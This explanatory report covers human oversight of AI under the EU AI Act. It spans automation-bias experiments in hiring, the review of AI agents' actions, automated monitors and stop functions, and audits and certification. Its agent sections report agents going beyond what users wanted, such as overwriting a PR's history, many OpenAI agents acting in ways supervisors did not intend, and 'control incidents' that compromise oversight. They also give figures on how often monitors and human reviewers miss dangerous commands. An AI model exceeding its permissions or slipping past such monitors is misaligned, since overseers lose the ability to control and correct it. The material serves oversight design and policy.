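The recruiter's rates of 60 and 10 per cent give a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.5. Suppose her manager tells her to change a mark only when she is very sure. Her criterion rises, and both her false alarms and her hits become rarer. If her sensitivity stays the same and the evidence follows the bell curves that the model assumes, even the best possible criterion would only reduce the errors from 50 to about 47, with her catching about one wrong mark in eight.

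Doubling her sensitivity would help far more. She could catch 60 per cent of the wrong marks while wrongly changing only two or three correct ones, which would leave about 22 errors. Giving a reviewer better information, such as a reference or a short phone call with the applicant, therefore helps much more than telling her to be more careful or sceptical.

The calculation depends on someone knowing which marks are wrong. When the marks concern unfairness, people may disagree about which are wrong even when they have the same figures. Laux and Ruschemeier repeat an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider treats a hiring system as fair if it selects each group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test,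 but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably attribute the gap to either discrimination or chance, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's 80 per cent threshold.

### What the experiments found

In the best-known summary of the older research, a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. Wilson and colleagues report its main results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining people and AI improved performance where people had been better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI had been better.

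The break-even calculation offers a likely explanation. People can often tell which outputs are wrong if they know the task better than the system does, but they tend to overrule it in the wrong places if they know the task less well. The finding is still compatible with AI advice helping people. A supermarket chain that would otherwise rely on recruiters alone may gain from the ranking system, even if the recruiters' changes make the rankings less accurate.

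*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and their own judgement differed, and resisted its answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right.

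The 80 per cent figure makes oversight look better than it is because it leaves out every case in which the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI. People also disagreed with correct advice more often than with wrong advice, in 21 against 13 of every 100 cases. On these averages, people avoided about ten AI errors per 100 cases but added about 14 of their own by rejecting correct advice, which was more than they made by accepting wrong advice they had disagreed with.

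The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of discriminatory recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

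The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups of roughly equal size. One had no AI, another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the last saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove the bias over nationality.

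Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people often ignored both systems. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. The overrides were not aimed at the discriminatory advice, though an auditor who saw only how many there were might have taken them for vigilance.

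The experiment also rewarded people for choosing high performers, not for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either system. This limits how well the results apply to overseers whose only task is to prevent discrimination, but the setup may resemble many workplaces. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines.

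In other settings people follow a biased system much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, whereas people without AI chose each group equally often. Although 90 per cent is the maximum rather than the average, the gap between the two experiments is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how often overseers defer to AI.

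Benk and Miller's experiment shows that AI advice can change how people judge evidence without changing their accuracy. They asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some received recommendations produced with GPT-4, which were right 70 per cent of the time. Others could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not prevent this shift. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained professionals.

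People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept nearly the same criterion as the control group. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who simply received a recommendation. For a recruiter with 800 files a month, the difference would be more than four hours.

The AI systems in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Gaudeul and colleagues trained their models on data from only 528 people. Stronger models should make fewer errors, which lowers the acceptable false-alarm rate for an overseer. The remaining errors will probably also be harder to spot.

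### A case in which oversight helped

Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could check the list or skip it, then search the database themselves and contact the people they thought suitable.

The measure was women's selection rate divided by men's, so 1 means parity. In jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top suggestions and 0.79 among the suggested candidates they contacted. It rose to 0.85 once recruiters added people from their own searches. For recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81.

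Several conditions at Jobindex differed from those in the less successful experiments. The recruiters were doing their ordinary job with their own search tool, so they could find candidates the AI had missed. The company hid names, photos and gender. Candidates could respond to the recruiters' messages, which gave recruiters some feedback on their choices. Among the AI's suggestions, the ratio rose with the attention recruiters gave, from 0.65 for candidates they only saw to 0.74 for those whose details they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted.

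The study doesn't establish which of these conditions mattered. Recruiters chose which jobs to check, so those jobs may have differed from the rest. A ratio closer to 1 also doesn't show that recruiters corrected individual mistakes, because Jobindex doesn't know who was hired or who would have done the job best. Still, the study covers 27 months of real work and shows that people can reduce a system's bias when they have time and another way to find candidates.

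### Whether awareness and training help

The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, in Article 14, which requires the software company to make overseers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should fall on the supermarket chain instead, or at least on both companies. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias arises in the chain's offices, where the chain controls the recruiter's workload, her training, her working conditions and how her manager reacts when she changes a mark.

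They propose interpreting the deployer's duty to train and support overseers as including a duty to address automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases such as algorithm aversion. Otherwise a provider could meet its duty with a sentence in the manual, or design a system that makes overseers so doubtful that they reject good outputs.

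There is little evidence that a warning is enough to stop people from deferring to an AI system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, researchers told participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. The warning was about the system's bias rather than the participants' own tendency to defer, so it is not an exact test of Article 14, but it was more specific than the warnings in most manuals would be.

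Practice looks more promising. Benk and Miller gave every participant ten training rounds with feedback, and sensitivity was higher in the ten test rounds that followed. It improved most among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. However, people who received recommendations, with or without an explanation, also applied a lower standard of evidence (their criterion) in testing than in training.

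Feedback of this kind is scarce in hiring, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they could not tell whether their decisions were right, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. Training overseers with past applications that experienced recruiters had judged could provide some of that feedback.

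Explanations can make human oversight worse. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of a machine-learning system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The recruiter's screen, which shows the main factors behind each mark, could have the same effect. A recruiter who sees that the system rejected an applicant for a "five-year gap in employment" may take the gap as a good reason to reject her.

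Enforcing a duty of awareness would be difficult. A recruiter who confirms one wrong rejection may have been careless or may have honestly agreed with it, so proving automation bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and the timestamps of decisions. An expert could infer automation bias from logs showing 800 confirmations in an hour, for example, without knowing what the recruiter was thinking.

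### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame likewise protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. A recruiter with 20 seconds per file could easily end up in this position, because the log would record her name beside every wrongful rejection.

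Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. If an adviser approved a wrong category under these conditions, that would have been weak evidence that the adviser was at fault.

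Responsibility was more mixed when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators criticised her, but also found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, but people are known to be bad at the task Uber had given her, which was to watch a system that rarely needs help and take over within seconds when it does.

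The human overseer is not always the one blamed for an automated system's errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper checks. A royal commission later directed its strongest criticism at ministers and senior officials. The AI Act also places its duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual overseers, which should protect overseers from fines under the Act but not from losing their jobs.

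### Better jobs, second readers and institutional checks

Elish's argument is a serious objection to giving someone responsibility without power, but it doesn't settle whether a better-designed job would work. The EDPS recommends stable contracts, enough time for each review, and an organisation where people can override the system without fear of consequences. These measures address several known causes of automation bias. They also cost money, which may be why organisations that introduced AI to save labour have been slow to adopt them.

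A second person can also help if the work is arranged well. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In calculations with the ten datasets, this method was on average about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it required the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

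The method improves accuracy mainly by accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than people with advice, because people working independently often made the same mistake as the AI. It may therefore suit an employer that wants the most accurate decisions overall better than one worried chiefly about the AI's errors. It also works badly where people have no skill at the task. In a test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, and the method did worse than some forms of advice with explanations.

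Oversight can also include checks that look beyond single cases. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight and give the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager reviews individual applicants and receives a warning when poor sound may have spoiled a transcript. A technician monitors whether scores shift for particular groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported pattern is unfair. The technician could notice that the system underrates applicants with a foreign accent, which the manager might never see in one interview. People at each layer can also stop or bypass the system, so the manager does not carry all the responsibility.

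Before anyone uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The supermarket chain would then have to measure its recruiters' hits and false alarms before relying on them. If the recruiters failed, the chain would have to improve the system or not use it.

### The worth of a human decision

Some people would want a human to decide even if the human were less accurate. *Better together* (2025), a paper on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, describes human involvement as a normative and political choice that might remain even if oversight could be fully automated. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. An applicant may also feel she is owed the attention of someone who can understand why she spent five years at home and can be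 asked to explain the decision.

This is a good argument for having people make certain decisions, but it doesn't show that their presence makes a system safer. It also applies only if the person reads the application, because someone who confirms a mark without reading it gives the applicant neither attention nor an explanation. If a society values human decisions for their own sake, it should be willing to pay for the time they take and accept some additional errors. It would also have to decide who bears those errors, since applicants who lose a job through a recruiter's mistake may value her involvement less than the people who required it do.

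## Human oversight when people cannot review every action

Paying for more of the recruiter's time can work if the number of decisions stays manageable. That number may grow too large with AI agents, which carry out many steps toward a goal on their own. Suppose the software company turns its ranking system into an agent that reads applications, emails applicants about missing documents, books interviews and sends rejections. Across all the company's customers, the agent takes 10,000 actions a day (the numbers for this agent are invented).

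A common argument is that the usual kind of human oversight cannot work for AI agents. Oversight requires a person who understands an action, sees it in time and has the power to stop it. But an agent may act too fast for anyone to step in, too often for anyone to check everything, or too expertly for the reviewer to judge. If a company requires a person to approve every action, the approval becomes a formality. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accepts part of this argument in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale.

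### Approving 97 per cent of requests

The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they were willing to object when they could consider a whole approach. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with the permission checks switched off, which stopped the requests altogether.

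Anthropic tested people's attention with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the requests blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

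Using both the testers and the check would have caught only slightly more of the dangerous commands than the check alone (89.6 per cent compared with 89.0 per cent). The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. Data from real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the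 default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

### Supervising without approving

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

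Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interrupting an agent doesn't necessarily prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The study used Claude itself to classify these reasons.

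The claim that agents act too fast fits these data less well. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. An attentive user has time to stop such an agent, although it can take many actions within one turn. Speed is also partly a design choice, since the hiring agent could draft a rejection in a second and still hold it until Friday.

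Reviewers' expertise is harder to assess. IMDA warns that people who use agents to write code may lack the engineering knowledge to review it, and that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. In a separate sample of agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This could mean that reviewers lacked the expertise for complex tasks, or that those tasks have too many steps to approve one by one. In the test with dangerous commands, inattention is a likelier explanation than lack of expertise, because the danger was clear.

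These figures mostly concern one person and one agent. Supervising a large group of agents is probably harder. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a case in which many OpenAI agents acted in ways their supervisors had not intended.

### How many reviewers it takes

If people spend 30 seconds on each of the hiring agent's 10,000 daily actions, the review takes 83 hours a day, enough work for about ten full-time reviewers. If an automated monitor instead flags 2 per cent of the actions and people spend five minutes on each flag, the review takes about 17 hours a day, enough work for about two.

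| | Actions reviewed a day | Time per action | Total time | Full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 hours | About 10 |
| Flagged actions only | 200 | 5 minutes | 17 hours | About 2 |

The company saves four-fifths of the time, and each flagged action receives ten times as much attention. But people now see only what the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those, the two steps together catch:

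0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The other 28 per cent of harmful actions get through. If 50 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the monitor flags 40, the reviewers stop 36 of those, and 14 reach applicants.

If people reviewed every action and spent 30 seconds on each, they would have to recognise more than 72 per cent of the harmful ones to stop more than they would by reviewing only flagged actions. If they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about seven of the 50 harmful actions, and the review would cost five times as much. Flagging may also help reviewers stay alert, because one in five flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 200 overall.

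Reviewers see only the actions that the monitor flags, so even perfect reviewers could stop only 40 of the 50 harmful actions. With the same reviewers, a monitor that flagged 95 per cent of harmful actions would reduce the share that gets through from 28 to 14.5 per cent, but it would probably flag more harmless actions too. If it flagged 4 per cent of all actions, the company would need about four reviewers.

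Averages can also hide a bottleneck. If half of the day's 200 flags arrive within an hour, two reviewers need more than four hours to clear them. The company has to decide whether the agent waits or continues in the meantime. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors cannot be reached.

### Requirements that do not depend on reviewing everything

A standard could require several measures in place of approval for each action. The following clauses are invented.

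| Measure | Requirement for the hiring agent |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on permissions | "The agent shall have no access to functions that delete applications or send job offers." |
| Approval of irreversible actions | "The agent shall not send a rejection until a recruiter has confirmed it." |
| Alerts | "The system shall alert a recruiter within one minute if the agent tries to open files outside its task." |
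| Sampling afterwards | "A reviewer shall reread 100 randomly chosen unflagged actions each day." |
| Automated monitor | "The monitor shall flag at least 80 per cent of the harmful actions in the test set and report them to a named person." |
| Tested stop function | "The stop function shall halt all copies of the agent and hold their outgoing messages within ten seconds." |

Limits on permissions are the most dependable of these because they work even when nobody is watching. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions given to the agent, and as a rule of thumb an agent should have no more access than the person who authorises it. Willison also wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and it can still make mistakes within them, such as sending the wrong letter.

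Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would save much time in many uses. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions from agents that other companies had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the hiring agent would produce 80 such actions a day, which one full-time reviewer could check at five minutes each. The agent's actual share of irreversible actions would be higher, because its job includes sending letters.

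Dayos, a Singapore-based company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, combined several of these measures. According to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Role of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. |
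| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix. |
| 10% | Security changes | People do the work without the agent. |

The approach is sensible, but it works only if the scoring is accurate. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't undo the disclosure if the wrong person has already read a confidential file.

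X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection, and trains users to recognise that its agents may misinterpret unusual careers. But if an agent leaves a mother off the shortlist because of a career gap, the recruiter can catch the mistake only by also looking at the candidates who were left off.

Sampling can reveal such omissions, but slowly. In the capacity example, the monitor misses ten harmful actions among the 9,800 it does not flag. Checking 100 of these a day at five minutes each would take one more full-time reviewer, who would find a harmful action about once every ten days. That is too slow to help most of the affected applicants, but over a year it would give the company a rough estimate of how many harmful actions its monitor misses.

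An automated monitor supports human oversight only if its reports reach someone who can act on them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that normally blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides what to do, or the program stops if no user is available.

Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic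 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A stop function needs testing because an agent may have started other agents or scheduled messages for later. A button that stops only the first agent would leave the others running and the messages waiting to be sent. The company would also need a rule for restarting, or a busy manager might switch the agent back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

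### NIST, Singapore and the draft European standard

NIST began work on standards for agents in February 2026. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Identity matters for oversight because a log is of little use if nobody can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on this subject. NIST also plans to adapt its security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, although these adaptations focus on protecting information rather than on whether reviewers notice mistakes.

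*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, deals more directly with limited supervision. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise limits on its task or measures meant to ensure human oversight. They advise organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, shut down undesired activity, and verify containment before letting agents resume.

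Singapore's framework is also voluntary guidance, but it covers ordinary business uses. The government launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, regular audits of how well people review, and automated real-time monitoring. The revised version suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged companies to isolate agents from other systems, oversee them and restrict their access (Mascellino, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026).

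According to DIN, prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" for systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. The title does not show whether a provider must then redesign the system, add other safeguards or keep it off the market.

### Can a provider sell a system that nobody can oversee in time?

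On a strict reading of Article 14's duty to make effective oversight possible, a provider may not sell a high-risk system if nobody can intervene before it does harm. Other safeguards, however good, can hardly replace oversight, because it is meant particularly for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", a phrase that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes from Article 14.

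On a more permissive reading, oversight can be effective without giving people a chance to stop every action. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and *Human Oversight*, an online guide to the article, describes the article's focus as whether the measures suitably enable human operators. The Act's preamble mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The article requires human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that not every high-risk system needs it.

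Safety devices also support the permissive reading. An AI system might stop a saw blade within milliseconds of detecting a hand. No person could review that decision in time, and people would lose fingers if the system waited for approval. People can still oversee the device by testing it, reading its logs and taking the saw out of service if it fails.

The permissive reading seems to fit the text better, but not every fast system would satisfy it. Someone must still be able to notice harm and limit it before the risk becomes unacceptable. A hiring agent that sends thousands of rejections before anyone can review them would have trouble meeting this test, especially since the provider could delay the letters. If a system's errors were severe, irreversible and discovered only months later, the provider would struggle to comply under either reading.

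The word "technical" in the draft standard's title may matter here, because a company that does not want to pay ten reviewers faces a financial obstacle rather than a technical one. Gaube and colleagues say that what should happen when effective oversight is impossible or infeasible is still an open, fundamental question, and no court has yet had to decide it under Article 14. The article would not settle the question for many agents, because it covers only high-risk systems, which usually don't include agents that write ordinary software, for example.

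## Who audits AI systems and developers, and what a certificate shows

The AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems judge their own compliance. For example, a software company can decide for itself that a recruiter could step in before its hiring agent does harm, then sell the agent without outside approval. Customers, certifiers and regulators may also check, but they examine different things and have different powers.

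| Check | Who does it and who pays | What they examine | What can follow from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | The software company's own staff, at its expense | Its documents, processes and test results | The company has to fix the product before selling it |
| Customer audit | The supermarket chain or a firm it hires, usually at the chain's expense | Whatever the contract lets them see | The chain demands changes or buys elsewhere |
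| Certification | A certifier that the software company chooses and pays | A management system or product, against a standard | The company gets no certificate or loses the one it has |
| Inspection | A public authority, mostly with public money | Compliance with the law | Orders to fix or withdraw the product, and fines |

Customers need bargaining power to audit a vendor. A large chain can probably insist on seeing error rates for mothers, but a single shop that buys the same software may have to rely on the vendor's brochure.

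*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks into controls, which concern processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks for human oversight are controls, so an auditor who used only these checks would not count how many wrong marks the recruiter notices.

### Conformity assessment under Article 43

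Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for the Act's eight high-risk areas of use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, contains the current rules for regulated products.

| System | Procedure |
| --- | --- |
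| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other uses in seven of the eight listed areas | Internal control, without a notified body |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

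Under internal control, the provider checks its own work. According to the Act's Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies its quality management system, its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale, and examines the technical documentation against the essential requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. A CE marking on the ranking system would be the software company's own statement, although a buyer might take it for an official seal.

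Most of the listed high-risk uses can therefore reach the market without an outside audit. The Act's preamble describes this as an initial approach, adopted because certifiers had little experience with such risks. The Commission can later require notified bodies for hiring and the other six areas, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

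Internal control also involves no outside follow-up. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that it requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, whereas a notified body keeps checking the systems it has approved. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, consider this continued checking essential for AI because a system's behaviour can change with use. The software company would need a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If its system kept learning after sale, changes that the company had planned and documented in the first assessment would not count as substantial modifications.

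Under the Act, an AI safety component in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this rule's effect on custom-made medical devices, most of which need no such assessment. AI in these devices can fall outside the high-risk requirements even where a wrong output could contribute to a patient's death.

The July 2026 amendment did close another gap by requiring assessors to examine both the product and the company's quality management system. Under the original text, they could in some cases examine only the product. Jacobs and colleagues had warned that the Commission's proposed fix would create the opposite problem, an audit of the company that didn't test the product.

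### How many notified bodies there are

According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a company can become a notified body only if a national authority verifies and designates it. The authority must then inform the Commission and the other member states.

Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to start only after the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the medical AI that needs approval by August 2028. The association had already warned in 2025 that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

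DEKRA, a testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric AI systems, and described itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but a national authority still has to designate it.

The July 2026 amendment lets a body already notified under a product law assess the AI requirements too, if its earlier approval covered certain rules on independence and expertise. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This stopgap covers regulated products but not biometric systems. If the harmonised standards are still incomplete in December 2027 and no common specifications replace them, providers of new biometric systems will need notified bodies that may not exist yet.

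### What authorities can do after the sale

Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test a system and order the company to correct it. They can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which takes the system away from customers or disables it. Withdrawing the ranking system would protect people who apply to future customers, but only a recall would protect those who apply to the supermarket chain, which already uses it.

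An authority can use these powers only once a member state has set it up and staffed it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found in June 2026 that nine member states had clearly designated their authorities. Designation was partly clear in 12 others and unclear in the remaining six.

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. It can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers with false information. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

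The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A unit of this size can investigate a few serious cases but could hardly retest every new model.

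### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is a private arrangement in which a software company hires a certifier. The certifier first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether employees follow the documented processes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. If the auditors find a serious failure, the certifier withholds the certificate until the company corrects it. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later, but it cannot fine anyone or stop a sale.

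Anyone can print a certificate, so a careful buyer checks whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. They cover three main subjects:

- **Competence:** the audit team has to understand AI and its risks as well as management systems.
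- **Audit time:** the certifier has to allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work, which makes it harder to win customers by offering a quick audit.
- **Impartiality:** a certifier may not also work as a consultant on management systems, because it could end up judging its own advice.

These rules make the certifier more trustworthy, but its audit is still not a product test. Jacobs and colleagues note that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not show that a body can assess technical systems. For notified bodies that assess biometric AI, the European association of accreditation bodies instead prefers a standard for product certifiers.

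Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, in *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*. The certifier was Schellman, an American company accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system, and the announcement mentions processes for testing and monitoring, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities for oversight. The certificate does not show that any version of Claude is safe, that the company's risk thresholds are strict enough or that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour. Schellman did the initial audit before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

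The certificate is still useful to a customer that wants to know whether Anthropic assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own work. Other companies' certificates may cover much less. The software company, for example, could have its customer-service chatbot certified and leave out the ranking system. An advertisement with the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would not reveal the omission, so the supermarket chain should ask for the scope statement.

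### New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tool will be used.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can stay in use after the audit even if its results are very unequal.

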